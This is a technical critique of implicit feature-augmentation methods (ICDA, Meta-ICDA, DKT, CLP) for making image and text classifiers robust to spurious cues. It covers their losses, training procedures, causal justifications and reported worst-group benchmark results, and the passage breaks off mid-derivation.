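The training data have no labels for the right strength of each example, so Meta-ICDA evaluates strengths by their effect on a reference set. Each training step follows the pattern of MetaSAug. The small network, with weights $\Omega$, computes a strength for each of the $n$ training examples in the batch, and Meta-ICDA makes a trial update to the classifier's weights $W$ to reduce the ICDA loss with those strengths. It then updates $\Omega$ and the means and covariances of all classes to reduce the trial classifier's ordinary cross-entropy loss on $m$ reference examples. Finally, it recomputes the strengths and uses them in the real update to $W$.

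In symbols, the trial update and the update of the small network are

$$\hat W(\Omega) = W - \frac{\eta_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_W\, \ell_i(W, \alpha_i(\Omega))$$

$$\Omega^{new} = \Omega - \frac{\eta_2}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_\Omega\, \ell^{CE}_k(\hat W(\Omega))$$

The second gradient passes through the first update. If stronger augmentation of a training example would have improved the classifier on the reference set, the small network learns to augment examples with similar signals more strongly.

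However, the network controls only $\alpha_i$, which appears only in the last term of the ICDA loss, $\beta\alpha_i$. The strengths $\alpha_{i,c}$ still come from the cosine formula. With $\beta = 0.1$, the last term can increase an example's gradient by at most about 11%.

For difficult examples the effect is even smaller. Raising the strength for the dog in water from 0 to 1 would increase its gradient by only 0.6%, because the adjusted probability of "drake" is already 93%. Meta-ICDA therefore probably responds to the reference set mostly through the adjusted means and covariances. These can change much more, but they belong to classes rather than examples, so Meta-ICDA learns mostly class by class.

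### What the reference set has to contain

The reference loss can discourage a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on the reference set. Zhou and colleagues accordingly used a different set for each kind of problem:

- For unbalanced classes, ten images per class.
- For wrong labels, 1,000 images with clean labels.
- For unbalanced attributes, ten images from each of six clusters per class. A pretrained network computed features for a balanced validation set, and a clustering algorithm grouped the images of each class by those features.

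The first kind, which MetaSAug also uses, may contain no dogs in water. The clusters are more promising, and they can be made without naming an attribute. But they group images by whatever varies most in the pretrained features. If dogs differ more in breed than in background, the six clusters may be six kinds of dog, all on grass.

Zhou and colleagues tested only the version with fixed formulas, not Meta-ICDA, on Waterbirds, CelebA, Colored MNIST and CivilComments, because the competing methods did not use this kind of two-level training, called meta-learning. A reference set balanced by group would have been easy to assemble for these benchmarks, and testing Meta-ICDA with one would have shown whether learning the statistics helps against a known spurious attribute.

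### Shifting towards the likeliest wrong class

*Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Dynamic Knowledge Transfer* does without a reference set. Its method, DKT, treats the wrong class with the highest predicted probability as the spuriously correlated class $c$. Its example is a pigeon with dark feathers, which a classifier may take for a crow because dark feathers are common among crows and rare among pigeons. The augmented features have the distribution

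$$\tilde h_i \sim \mathcal{N}\left(h_i + \alpha_i\mu_c,\; \beta_i\Sigma_y + \alpha_i\Sigma_c\right)$$

In DKT, $\alpha_i$ sets the size of the shift towards the wrong class, $\beta_i$ sets the amount of variation from the example's own class (ICDA's $\beta$ is unrelated), and $\gamma_i$ sets how many copies the example gets. DKT multiplies $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ by the fraction of training completed, so both start near zero.

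This choice solves a problem ICDA has on two-class benchmarks, where it does not shift correctly classified examples towards the other class. In DKT, the most likely wrong class for a waterbird is always "landbird", so DKT adds some of the landbird mean, and with it some land background, to every waterbird.

DKT's shifts can also be much larger. The smallest allowed value of $\alpha_i$ is 0.1, which at the end of training moves an example about as far as ICDA moves the dog in water. The largest is 1, which adds the whole drake mean, (−2, 2). Both dogs would keep the label "dog", but the one on grass would move from (2, −1) to (0, 1), with no trace of a dog's body, and the one in water would move from (1, 1.5) to (−1, 3.5), with the body of a duck.

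The paper acknowledges that a shift may include intrinsic attributes of the wrong class. According to the paper, the small size of the shifts and the unchanged label should push the classifier towards other intrinsic attributes of the true class. This is plausible at 0.1 but hard to defend at 1, unless the feature vector describes many core attributes that the two classes do not share.

The derivation of the loss is the same as ISDA's. With $v_j = w_j - w_y$ as before, the result is

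$$\mathcal{L}_{DKT} = \sum_i \gamma_i \log\left(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{u_j - u_y + \alpha_i v_j^\top\mu_c + \frac{1}{2}v_j^\top(\beta_i\Sigma_y + \alpha_i\Sigma_c)v_j}\right)$$

This loss is simpler than the ICDA loss and closer to its derivation. Each example has only one wrong class, so nothing has to be merged or dropped. For fixed $\alpha_i$, $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$, the loss is a true upper bound on the weighted loss over the shifted features. It has no term for class frequency.

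### The strategy network

A two-layer strategy network sets the three numbers for each example. For $C$ classes, its $2C + 6$ inputs are the predicted probability of each class, the cosine with each class weight vector, and six other signals. Those six are the loss, its gradient, uncertainty, margin, class proportion and "forgetfulness", which usually means how often a classifier misclassifies an example it earlier got right. Unlike Meta-ICDA's ten signals, these inputs show which wrong classes the example resembles.

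Each of the three numbers can be 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, which gives 1,000 possible strategies. The network outputs probabilities for the options, and DKT uses them to draw one strategy $A_i$ at random for each example. The classifier then takes a gradient step on the loss computed with those strategies.

Ordinary gradients can't pass through a random draw, so DKT trains the strategy network with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992. The algorithm relies on the identity

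$$\nabla_\Omega\, \mathrm{E}[\mathcal{L}] = \mathrm{E}\left[\mathcal{L}\,\nabla_\Omega \log p(A \mid \xi, \Omega)\right]$$

where $\xi$ is the list of inputs and $\Omega$ the weights of the strategy network. Averaging the right-hand side over a batch of $n$ examples gives the update

$$\Omega^{new} = \Omega - \frac{\eta_2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}_i\, \nabla_\Omega \log p(A_i \mid \xi_i, \Omega)$$

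Every update makes the drawn strategy less likely, and more so when the loss is high. On average, strategies with a low loss therefore gain probability. The estimate is noisy because a difficult example has a high loss under almost any strategy, and the formula subtracts no baseline to correct for that.

### Should the strategy network lower the loss or raise it?

Under this rule, the strategy network minimises the same loss as the classifier, on the same training examples. The dog example illustrates the consequence. The table gives the DKT loss at the end of training when all three numbers are equal.

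| $\alpha = \beta = \gamma$ | Dog on grass | Dog in water |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0007 | 0.217 |
| 0.5 | 0.193 | 3.13 |
| 1 | 4.51 | 11.5 |

The weakest augmentation has the lowest loss for both dogs, and this would usually be true with other numbers too. A larger $\beta_i$ can't lower the loss, because it multiplies a variance. A larger $\gamma_i$ always raises it, because the formula adds the weighted losses without dividing by the sum of the weights. With two classes, a larger $\alpha_i$ also raises it as long as $v_c^\top\mu_c$ is positive, which is normally true when the last layer classifies the average member of class $c$ correctly. With more classes there can be exceptions, but the most likely wrong class usually dominates the sum.

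A strategy network that minimised this loss would thus choose 0.1 for every example. If it gave the weakest and strongest strategies equal probability for the dog in water, a REINFORCE step would on average raise the weakest strategy's logit by 2.82$\eta_2$ and lower the strongest's by the same amount. The objective does not reward robustness, which Meta-ICDA uses the reference set to encourage.

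The paper's convergence theorem suggests the opposite, that the strategy network maximises the loss. It assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the network's weights, which means that it curves downwards everywhere. Such a loss has one highest point, and its lowest points lie at the edges of the permitted region. Proofs of this kind normally concern a classifier that minimises a loss while an opponent maximises it, as in adversarial training. The final proceedings text does not resolve the conflict. It describes updating the strategy network by gradient descent and mentions an "inner minimization process", but it keeps the assumption of strong concavity.

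The assumption is doubtful in either case. With only two strategies to choose from, the expected loss is an S-shaped function of the difference between their logits, so it curves downwards on one side and upwards on the other. Even if the assumption held, the theorem would guarantee only that the classifier's weights come close to a point where the gradient is zero, and the classifier could still rely on backgrounds there.

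Maximising the loss would not make the strategies depend on the example either. In the two-class case, each number would go to 1 for every example, for the same reason that minimising sends each to 0.1. To give different examples different strengths, an objective would need to penalise both too much augmentation and too little.

On ImageNet-GLT, a version of ImageNet with unbalanced classes and attributes, the strategy network's reported averages of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both start at about 0.5, the middle of the range. Early in training $\beta$ is higher than $\alpha$, and later it is lower. The paper attributes this to the network favouring good features first and robustness later.

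The objective does not obviously explain this switch. Raising $\alpha$ usually increases the objective more than raising $\beta$ does, because it adds the wrong class's mean as well as its covariance. Minimisation should therefore keep $\alpha$ below $\beta$, as in the early phase, and maximisation should keep $\alpha$ above $\beta$, as in the later phase.

If the strategy network learns slowly, its choices stay close to random, and each example gets a different mixture of shifts at every step. This variation alone may explain why DKT works. The paper compares several forms of the feature distribution but doesn't compare learned strategies with fixed or random ones, so we can't tell whether learning the strategies helps.

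Meta-IADA (2024), an earlier, related method by DKT's four authors and a fifth researcher, also alters deep features through a loss. Its full name includes "implicit adversarial data augmentation". "Adversarial" normally describes changes that raise the loss, and such changes would fit the theorem better than DKT's own objective does.

### Learning the logit changes directly

ISDA, ICDA and DKT all in effect add terms to the logits during training. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) train a network to output these terms directly, without the means and covariances. Their method, CLP, feeds the same ten signals as Meta-ICDA into a two-layer network. The training loss for an example is the cross-entropy of $u_i + \delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is this network's output.

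This gives CLP more freedom than a formula but less information, because none of the ten signals identifies the wrong class that an example resembles. If a dog in water and a white dog in snow had the same signals, they would get the same logit changes, although the first needs a larger margin against "drake" and the second against "polar bear".

What CLP adds is a reference set that shows what should and should not matter. It contains two kinds of altered image:

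- With the object removed and the gap filled in, a photograph of a drake on a pond gets the label "not drake". Its loss is $-\log(1 - q_{drake})$, so a classifier that still gives "drake" a probability of 90% has a loss of 2.30, and one that gives it 10% has a loss of 0.11.
- With the object kept and the background replaced, the photograph keeps the label "drake" and the ordinary loss.

The paper calls the first kind counterfactual and the second factual. The second is closer to the earlier example of a bird moved to a new background with its label unchanged.

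The updates alternate as in Meta-ICDA, but the feedback is weaker. In Meta-ICDA the reference loss depends only on the trial classifier, whereas in CLP the network also adds its output to the logits of the reference images. The network can therefore lower the reference loss by correcting those logits directly, without improving the classifier. Such corrections would not help on new images, because most of the signals require the true label.

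CLP also penalises the classifier for responding to the background. If $r_{i,k}$ is 1 for pixels of the object and 0 for the rest, the penalty for image $i$ is

$$R_i = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_k (1 - r_{i,k})\left(\partial q_{y}/\partial x_{i,k}\right)^2}{\sum_k (1 - r_{i,k})}$$

This penalty is $\lambda$ times the average squared effect that a small change in a background pixel has on the probability of the true class. It applies to both the training images and the reference images, and it affects the classifier whether or not the learned logit changes are good. Any gain from CLP could therefore come partly from this penalty.

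### How much each method needs to be told

The penalty requires a mask marking the object's pixels in every training image. Where a dataset has no masks, CLP gets them from a network that separates foregrounds from backgrounds. It uses the rectangle around the object, since an exact outline would reveal the object's shape even after its removal. On Waterbirds, the reference set also starts with ten training images from each of the four groups, so those 40 images need background labels.

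| Method | Information beyond class labels | Judgement about what is spurious |
|---|---|---|
| ICDA | none | none |
| DKT | none | none |
| Meta-ICDA | a reference set that is balanced or has clean labels | implied by how the set is balanced |
| CLP | a reference set and object masks for all images | the background is irrelevant |

CLP's extra information is a mask that separates the water from the body, which addresses the weakness that the duck-shaped dog shows in the other methods. However, the masks help only with backgrounds. The paper suggests handling colour in the same way, with reference images in which a misleading colour appears on the wrong object or the right object appears in random colours, but a person must first suspect that the colour is misleading.

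## Are the altered features counterfactuals?

ICDA and DKT get no information about which attributes are spurious, yet both papers call some of the features they produce counterfactual. The word has an exact meaning in causal inference. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, use the definition of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has three steps. For the photograph of the dog in water, they are:

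1. Abduction: recover the factors that produced the photograph, such as the dog's body, its pose and the water.
2. Action: give one factor a new value, such as grass instead of water, and leave the others alone.
3. Prediction: work out the photograph that the new factors would produce.

A counterfactual for an image of a dog in water could be the same dog in the same pose, on grass. The first step in producing it is to work out which part of the feature vector describes the dog and which part describes the water. ICDA and DKT both skip this step, so neither can deliberately hold the dog fixed. Their shifts could still come close to a counterfactual if the statistics of the other class happened to change only the scene.

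### The causal argument for ICDA

In the first version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues justify ICDA with a causal argument from *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2020). That paper uses the example of photographs of cows and camels. The country a photograph comes from affects both the animal and the landscape, since a photograph from Switzerland is more likely to show a cow on a green pasture than a camel or a desert. The country is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things occur together although neither causes the other.

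Call the confounder $c$, the class $y$ and the setting $d$. The class produces the core features $h_y$, such as the animal's shape, and the setting produces the other features $h_d$, such as the colours of the landscape. Both go into the picture, $x = f(h_d, h_y)$. The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In the training data, a confounder links the setting to the class.
2. The features of a picture have a core part, which depends on the class, and a non-core part, which depends on the setting.
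3. Augmentation changes only the non-core part.
4. Training on the augmented data therefore imitates training on data from an intervention, as if someone had moved cows into deserts and camels onto pastures.

The first premise isn't quite true of the benchmarks. Sagawa and colleagues chose the backgrounds in Waterbirds according to the bird, so the class itself determines the background and no confounder is needed. This matters little, because assigning backgrounds at random would break that link too.

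The second premise holds for the Waterbirds pictures, which consist of a bird pasted onto a background. It is less certain for feature vectors, because in the skin-lesion experiment described earlier, some neurons seemed to respond to the lesion in some images and to the coloured patch in others.

Ilse and colleagues give an exact condition for the third premise:

$$\mathrm{aug}(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(\mathrm{do}(h_d), h_y)$$

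Here $\mathrm{do}(h_d)$ means fixing the non-core features regardless of what would normally determine them. Altering the finished picture must give the same result as altering the setting before taking it. A random change of hue meets this condition if colour depends only on the setting.

They also acknowledge that one usually can't check the condition in practice. An augmentation may miss some of the features that depend on the setting, and may also alter core features. They argue that it can still be useful if weakening the spurious correlation helps more than damaging the core features hurts. The case for ICDA therefore depends on how much of each shift affects the core features.

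### The drake mean includes a duck's body

Zhou and colleagues write that ICDA intervenes on non-causal attributes while preserving the core features of the object. But no step of the method enforces this, and the drake mean includes features of a duck's body as well as of water. In the dog and drake example, exactly half of the mean's effect on the logits comes through the body-shape entry. The shift moves the dog in water from (1, 1.5) to about (0.80, 1.70), whereas a change of scene alone would leave the first entry, body shape, at 1.

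Subtracting the dogs' mean from the drakes' mean wouldn't solve the problem, because the two classes differ in their bodies as well as their surroundings. Upchurch and colleagues isolated the effect of glasses by comparing men who wore them with similar men who didn't. The equivalent here would be the mean of dogs in water minus the mean of dogs on grass, but computing that requires scene labels, which ICDA is designed not to need.

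*Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Dynamic Knowledge Transfer* replies that small shifts with the original label push the classifier towards other core attributes. This reply is stronger for real networks than for the two-entry example, where one number covers both dog-like and duck-like bodies. In a ResNet-50, the network used for the image benchmarks, no entry of the feature vector is ever negative. Suppose one entry responds to a dog's ears and another to feathers. Drakes then have a high mean for feathers and a mean near zero for ears, so adding the drake mean adds feathers and water but leaves the ears as they were.

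Training on such a vector with the label "dog" teaches the classifier to give more weight to ears, as predicted in the reply, but also less weight to feathers as a sign of a drake. The photographs of actual drakes have to counteract the second effect. The altered vector represents something like a dog with a faint drake pasted over it. It may be useful for training, but it isn't a counterfactual in Pearl's sense, because more than one factor has changed.

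The paper also compares four forms of the shift on ImageNet-GLT: the own class's covariance alone, the other class's mean and covariance alone, both covariances without a mean, and both covariances with the other class's mean. The last was the most accurate. So the mean seems to help, but this comparison doesn't show whether the gain comes from the background in the mean, such as water, or from the other class's own features, such as feathers. An experiment on Waterbirds could, because its background labels would let researchers remove either part of the mean.

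### Why class statistics can't separate the body from the scene

Even a better formula can't identify the scene from class means and covariances if these are the same for the core and spurious attributes. Suppose that each animal has one number for how dog-like its body is and another for how much land surrounds it. Dogs average 1 on both and drakes average −1 on both, with equal variances. Swapping the two numbers would leave every class mean and covariance matrix unchanged, so a formula that uses only these statistics must treat the body and the scene alike.

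Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, use a model of this kind. The class $y$ is 1 or −1, and the core features $x_r$ and spurious features $x_s$ are normally distributed around means that depend on it:

$$x_r \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_r, \sigma_r^2 I) \qquad x_s \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_s, \sigma_s^2 I)$$

A linear model then predicts $y$ by least squares. With one feature of each kind, and with $\mu_r$, $\mu_s$ and both variances equal to 1, the weights can be worked out for different training sets:

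| Training data | Weight on core feature | Weight on spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Original examples | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Plus copies with the spurious mean reversed | 0.50 | 0 |
| Plus copies with the other class's mean added | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The copies in the last two rows keep their labels. The copies in the second row are what an intervention on the scene would produce, and the model learns from them to ignore the scene. The copies in the third row resemble DKT's largest shift, without the random scatter. Training on them lowers both weights, but the model still relies on the two features equally. Adding the same scatter to both features would not change this equal reliance.

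ICDA sets its strengths separately for each example, but this doesn't distinguish scene from body either, because a dog in an unusual scene and a dog with an unusual body can have the same cosine with the drake weights. ICDA therefore favours the body overall only if unusual scenes are more common or more extreme than unusual bodies among the dogs.

Real attributes rarely have identical statistics, so exceptions in the data can distinguish them. If the scene is misleading for 5% of dogs and the body is never misleading, the scene varies more within the class, and the covariance term penalises it more. But the term favours the more regular attribute, which may not be the core one. In the Colored MNIST training set, colour agrees with the label 80% of the time and shape only 75%, so the term favours colour.

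Even complete knowledge of the training distribution wouldn't be enough to determine which attribute is spurious. Liu and colleagues point out that which features count as causal depends on what the model is for. Photographs of dogs on land and drakes on water could also be used to train a landscape classifier, and the animals would then be the spurious attribute.

The information has to come from somewhere else, such as earlier training. Kirichenko and colleagues' network, for example, learned to represent birds well from training on ImageNet. Earlier training makes the core attributes more prominent in the feature vector, but it doesn't identify them as core.

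ICDA and DKT don't use a reference set with equal numbers from every group, though one would be more direct. In such a set, waterbirds and landbirds have the same average background and differ only in their bodies.

Ilse and colleagues use labels for the settings instead. Their algorithm starts from a list of ten standard image changes, such as hue shifts, rotations and flips. For each one, it trains a classifier to predict the setting from the altered pictures, and it keeps the changes that make the setting hardest to predict. A change that hid the whole picture would also pass this test, so a person must first check that every change on the list leaves the class recognisable.

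### Is a class normally distributed?

Both methods assume that the shifts follow a normal distribution, which has a single peak, but a class with two kinds of background has two clusters. In the Waterbirds training set, for example, about 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 5% are on land, with none in between.

The assumption affects the size of the penalty. Suppose again that changing the background from water to land raises the landbird logit by 4 relative to the waterbird logit. If the random shifts followed the two clusters exactly, with $\lambda = 1$, the derivation of the surrogate loss would add

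$$\log(0.95 + 0.05e^4) - 0.2 = 1.10$$

to the landbird logit. The subtraction of 0.2 keeps the average shift at zero. The normal formula adds half the variance, which is only $\frac{1}{2} \times 0.95 \times 0.05 \times 16 = 0.38$. It replaces rare but large changes with frequent small ones, and so gives about a third of the penalty that the same birds would justify.

This matters most when a single binary attribute dominates the difference between the logits, as a strong spurious attribute may. If many weakly related features contribute, their sum is usually closer to a normal distribution, even if the individual features are not normally distributed.

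The size of the covariance matrix looks like a more serious problem. A ResNet-50 feature vector has 2,048 entries, so the matrix contains about 2.1 million separate numbers, and there are only 1,113 waterbirds to estimate them from. With one feature vector per bird, the estimated matrix has zero variance in at least 936 directions.

However, the loss uses the matrix only to compute $v^\top\Sigma v$, the variance of the difference between two logits. For a fixed $v$, 1,113 birds are enough to estimate this variance with a standard error of about 4%. But training chooses $v$ using the same birds, so the classifier can lower the penalty by moving weight to directions in which these birds happen not to vary, even if other waterbirds do.

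### When accurate counterfactuals help

There are good theoretical reasons to train on counterfactuals that change only the intended features. Reddy and colleagues measure the confounding between a core factor and a spurious one as twice their mutual information. Mutual information is how much knowing one factor reduces uncertainty about the other. In the Waterbirds training set, using the class as a proxy for the core factor, knowing the background removes 0.54 of the 0.78 bits of uncertainty about the class.

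Intervening on the core factor, the spurious factors or both provably reduces the confounding to zero. So one can keep the background, put a randomly chosen bird in front of it, and give the image the new bird's label.

The proof covers only the new images, but the training set still contains the originals. Adding one copy of every Waterbirds image, with a background drawn independently of class, would lower the mutual information between class and background in the combined set from 0.54 to 0.12 bits. Adding a copy of every bird on the opposite background instead would reduce it to zero.

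The proof also assumes that the generator can recover the separate factors. Reddy and colleagues trained their generators on the part of the training data in which the factors were not correlated, so they had to know which images those were. Even then, accuracy depended heavily on the quality of the generator. On a version of MNIST in which colour and line thickness were correlated with the digit, ordinary training reached 69.8% accuracy. Adding images from a diffusion model raised this to 80.3%, while adding images from a generative adversarial network lowered it to 61.3%, although both generators were meant to perform the same intervention.

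Counterfactuals can also do harm by changing too little. Joshi and He study edits that change the core features and the label together, as when someone rewrites a sentence so that it no longer follows from another. In their setup, a linear model learns to ignore the spurious features if the edits move all the core features to the other class's mean. If the edits change only some of the core features, the model also learns to ignore the rest, because they stay the same when the label flips, as spurious features do.

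Augmentation is worse than no augmentation if the edited features are a small enough part of the core. Joshi and He put the threshold at about 77% of the squared length of $\mu_r$, when $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ have length 1 and the variances are 1, but solving their equations directly gives 50%. If the edited features make up a share $a$ of the squared length, the error is $(1-a)/(2+2a)$, compared with 1/6 for no augmentation. The error is 0.27 when the share is 30% and 0.03 when it is 90%.

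Their experiments show the same effect in text. They fine-tuned a language model, RoBERTa, to decide how one sentence relates to another. Each training set had 1,400 examples, either ordinary ones or pairs of original and edited sentences with only one type of edit.

| Edits in training | Accuracy on insertions | Accuracy on replaced words | Accuracy on negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
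| Insertions | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 76.4% | 77.1% | 66.8% |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions but lowered it on replaced words and negations. Training on replaced phrases, a broader category, raised accuracy slightly on insertions and replaced words but lowered it by 2.5 points on negations. Including more types of edit in a training set of the same size also raised accuracy on a different dataset. But on yes-or-no questions about a passage, training with replaced words improved accuracy on all five types of edit tested.

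ICDA and DKT keep the label but move every attribute towards the other class, so they change too much rather than too little.

Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, work out what inaccurate counterfactuals cost. In their main example, a classifier diagnoses patients from clinical notes, and the writing style of the doctor or nurse is the spurious attribute. The counterfactuals are the notes that each of $K$ caregivers would have written about the same patient. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error rate of a classifier on data where style and diagnosis are unrelated is at most

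$$\hat R_{aug} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} d(\hat P_c, P_c) + \lambda_{aug}$$

The first term is the error rate on the augmented training set, and $N$ is the number of original notes. The distance $d$ measures how far the generated notes in style $c$ are from the notes that caregiver $c$ would have written. The last term is the extra error from choosing the best classifier for the generated notes instead of the real ones. The last two terms are zero when the counterfactuals are perfect.

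The alternative, giving rare combinations more weight, needs more data when the spurious correlation is strong. In Waterbirds, each waterbird on land would count 14.7 times. By a standard measure of effective sample size, the 4,795 weighted images would be equivalent to only about 1,190 equally weighted ones, a loss that perfect counterfactuals avoid.

The bound gives no useful guarantee for ICDA and DKT because it uses total variation distance, which reaches its maximum when two distributions don't overlap. A ResNet-50 produces no negative features, but adding a normally distributed shift in 2,048 dimensions will almost always make at least one entry negative, so the distance is close to its maximum. A different distance might be less strict, but computing it would still require examples of true counterfactual features.

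Feder and colleagues also assume that the spurious attribute has labels, and that patient records explain any link between who wrote a note and what each caregiver would have written. They tested imperfect counterfactuals on artificial data with an attribute that had eight values. A perfect counterfactual shifted the attribute's mean to that of another value, and an imperfect one shifted it only part of the way. Augmentation beat the alternatives even when the shifts covered only about a fifth of the distance and the correlation was strong. The shifts never changed the core features, so the result provides little evidence about shifts that do.

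Their experiment on restaurant reviews shows that careless augmentation can reduce accuracy. Mentions of food were correlated with a review's rating in the training data but not in the test data. Ordinary training gave 64% accuracy, and adding reviews that a language model had written without matched examples lowered it to 62%. When the language model instead rewrote each review in the style of a matched one that differed in whether it mentioned food, accuracy rose to 75%.

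### Pictures and heat maps

Zhou and colleagues offer more direct evidence by turning augmented feature vectors back into images. In their examples, ICDA changes the scene and the viewpoint more than ISDA and RISDA do, but the object stays recognisable. If these examples were typical, they would suggest that the core content in the shifts is mostly harmless.

The images are weak evidence because a feature vector has far fewer numbers than a photograph, so the procedure that draws the image must add most of the detail. A procedure that favours natural-looking images would tend to hide traces of feathers on a dog. The paper includes only a few examples and doesn't measure how often the object stays the same. Upchurch and colleagues, by contrast, had 136 people judge their edited faces. The images also can't represent the final ICDA loss, because its changes to the logits don't, in general,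 correspond to any single feature vector.

Both papers also use Grad-CAM, a method that colours the regions of a photograph that contributed most to a class's score. In one example, a classifier trained with ISDA labels a Brittany spaniel "drake" and its map highlights the water, while a classifier trained with ICDA identifies the breed correctly and its map highlights the dog. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Dynamic Knowledge Transfer* includes similar maps for ISDA and DKT. Zhou and colleagues include photographs that both classifiers mislabel.

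If each map explains the class that its classifier predicted, as is usual, the comparison is uneven because one map shows the evidence for "drake" and the other for "Brittany spaniel". A single classifier could produce both maps from the same photograph. A fairer comparison would map the same class for both classifiers, over a random sample of photographs, and report how much of the colour falls on the animal. Even then, a highlighted dog wouldn't prove that the classifier used the dog's body, because the features computed at one point in a photograph also depend on the pixels around it, including the water.

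## Do classifiers trained this way resist spurious cues?

Heat maps are open to interpretation, but worst-group accuracy reflects actual mistakes, such as misclassifying waterbirds on land because the classifier relies on the background. *Implicit Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou and Wu, 2023), the first version of the ICDA paper, compares ICDA with nine other methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, Colored MNIST and CivilComments. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Dynamic Knowledge Transfer* compares DKT with ordinary training and twelve other methods on the same four benchmarks. Both papers use a ResNet-50 to classify images and DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify text.

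### Worst-group results

The competing methods use a range of remedies. "Background" in this list stands for whatever the spurious attribute is.

- Upweighting gives examples from small groups more weight in the loss.
- GroupDRO minimises the loss of the group where the classifier is currently doing worst.
- LISA trains on blends of two examples that share a class but differ in background, or share a background but differ in class.
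- IRM penalises features that would need a different last layer for each background, and IB-IRM also limits how much information the features carry.
- V-REx penalises differences in loss between backgrounds, and CORAL penalises differences in the covariances of the features.
- Fish favours updates that reduce the loss on every background at once, and DomainMix blends examples from different backgrounds.
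- CNC trains one classifier in the ordinary way, then trains a second to give similar features to examples of the same class that the first one labelled differently.
- PDE starts with a small set balanced by group and gradually adds the rest of the training data.

The DKT comparison also includes DISC, which looks for concepts that act as unreliable cues, and two methods that generate counterfactual images. The results for CLP cover only Waterbirds and come from the paper by Zhou and colleagues that introduced it. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with average accuracy in brackets.

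| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7 (97.0) | 47.8 (94.9) | 0.1 (27.8) | 56.1 (92.2) |
| Upweighting | 88.0 (95.1) | 83.3 (92.9) | 66.0 (72.2) | 69.2 (89.8) |
| IRM | 75.6 (87.5) | 77.8 (94.0) | 70.3 (72.1) | 66.3 (88.8) |
| GroupDRO | 90.6 (91.8) | 87.2 (92.1) | 68.6 (72.3) | 70.0 (89.9) |
| LISA | 89.2 (91.8) | 89.3 (92.4) | 73.3 (74.0) | 72.6 (89.2) |
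| CNC | 88.5 (90.8) | 88.9 (89.9) | 77.3 (90.9) | 68.8 (81.7) |
| PDE | 90.5 (92.4) | 91.1 (92.1) | 75.9 (78.1) | 72.7 (86.9) |
| ICDA | 90.7 (92.9) | 90.7 (93.3) | 75.3 (76.1) | 73.5 (91.1) |
| CLP | 91.8 (93.3) | – | – | – |
| DKT | 92.6 (95.5) | 92.3 (94.6) | 78.4 (91.5) | 76.0 (92.3) |

On Waterbirds, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy is 33 points with ordinary training but only 2.2 with ICDA and 2.9 with DKT. Average accuracy is also lower (by 4.1 points for ICDA), as one would expect from a classifier that relies less on the background. If these figures are right, classifiers trained with either method resist the background much better than an ordinary one.

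The evidence that these methods beat other remedies is weaker. ICDA leads the best competing method in its own comparison by 0.1 points on Waterbirds, 1.4 on CelebA, 2.0 on Colored MNIST and 0.9 on CivilComments. DKT leads by 1.9, 1.3, 1.1 and 3.3 points respectively. DKT's results come from three runs with different random seeds, but neither paper gives the spread between runs on these benchmarks. Neither paper includes last-layer retraining, which did slightly better than DKT on Waterbirds in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, but worse on CelebA and CivilComments.

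The baselines probably weren't rerun either. All eight of DKT's scores for ordinary training are within 0.13 points of those in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, the LISA paper. Separate attempts at ordinary training on Waterbirds have differed by as much as 18 points, so such close agreement suggests that the scores come from the same runs. ICDA's comparison has no row for ordinary training. Part of the 27-point gain on Waterbirds could therefore come from differences in learning rate, stopping time or other details of training. Ruling that out would require running the same code with the augmentation switched off.

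### Did the methods use group labels?

Upweighting, GroupDRO and LISA need a group label for every training example, but the ICDA and DKT losses need only class labels. Matching GroupDRO's performance without group labels would be an advantage, because labelling backgrounds takes work and someone must first suspect that the background is a spurious cue.

However, group labels can also be used to choose a method's settings. Zhou and Wu chose the final augmentation strength $\lambda_0$ from five values between 0.1 and 1, without stating which data or measure they used. The DKT paper doesn't explain how its learning rates or stopping time were chosen. Choosing any of these settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set would have required group labels for that set.

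Such choices can matter a lot. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ordinary training on Waterbirds early, worst-group accuracy was much lower, but average accuracy changed little.

Even a validation set without group labels can help if it is balanced, as it is for Waterbirds and Colored MNIST, because ignoring the cue raises a classifier's average accuracy on that set.

The choice is also noisy because the Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, so an accuracy near 90% on that group has a standard error of about 2.6 points. That is larger than any gap between GroupDRO, ICDA, CLP and DKT on this benchmark.

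CLP uses group labels openly, though only for the 40 Waterbirds images that start its reference set.

### Impossible scores on Colored MNIST

In the two-class version of Colored MNIST, a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a classifier that ignores colour should average about 75%. DKT averages 91.45%, and it may have exceeded 75% by using colour.

Using colour can't raise worst-group accuracy above 75%. Take the red test images. Suppose the classifier answers "class 1" for a fraction $p$ of the digits whose shape belongs to class 1 and for a fraction $r$ of the others. Three quarters of the images labelled class 1 have the matching shape, and the same is true of class 0. The two accuracies are therefore

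$$A_1 = 0.75p + 0.25r \qquad A_0 = 1 - 0.25p - 0.75r$$

and their sum is

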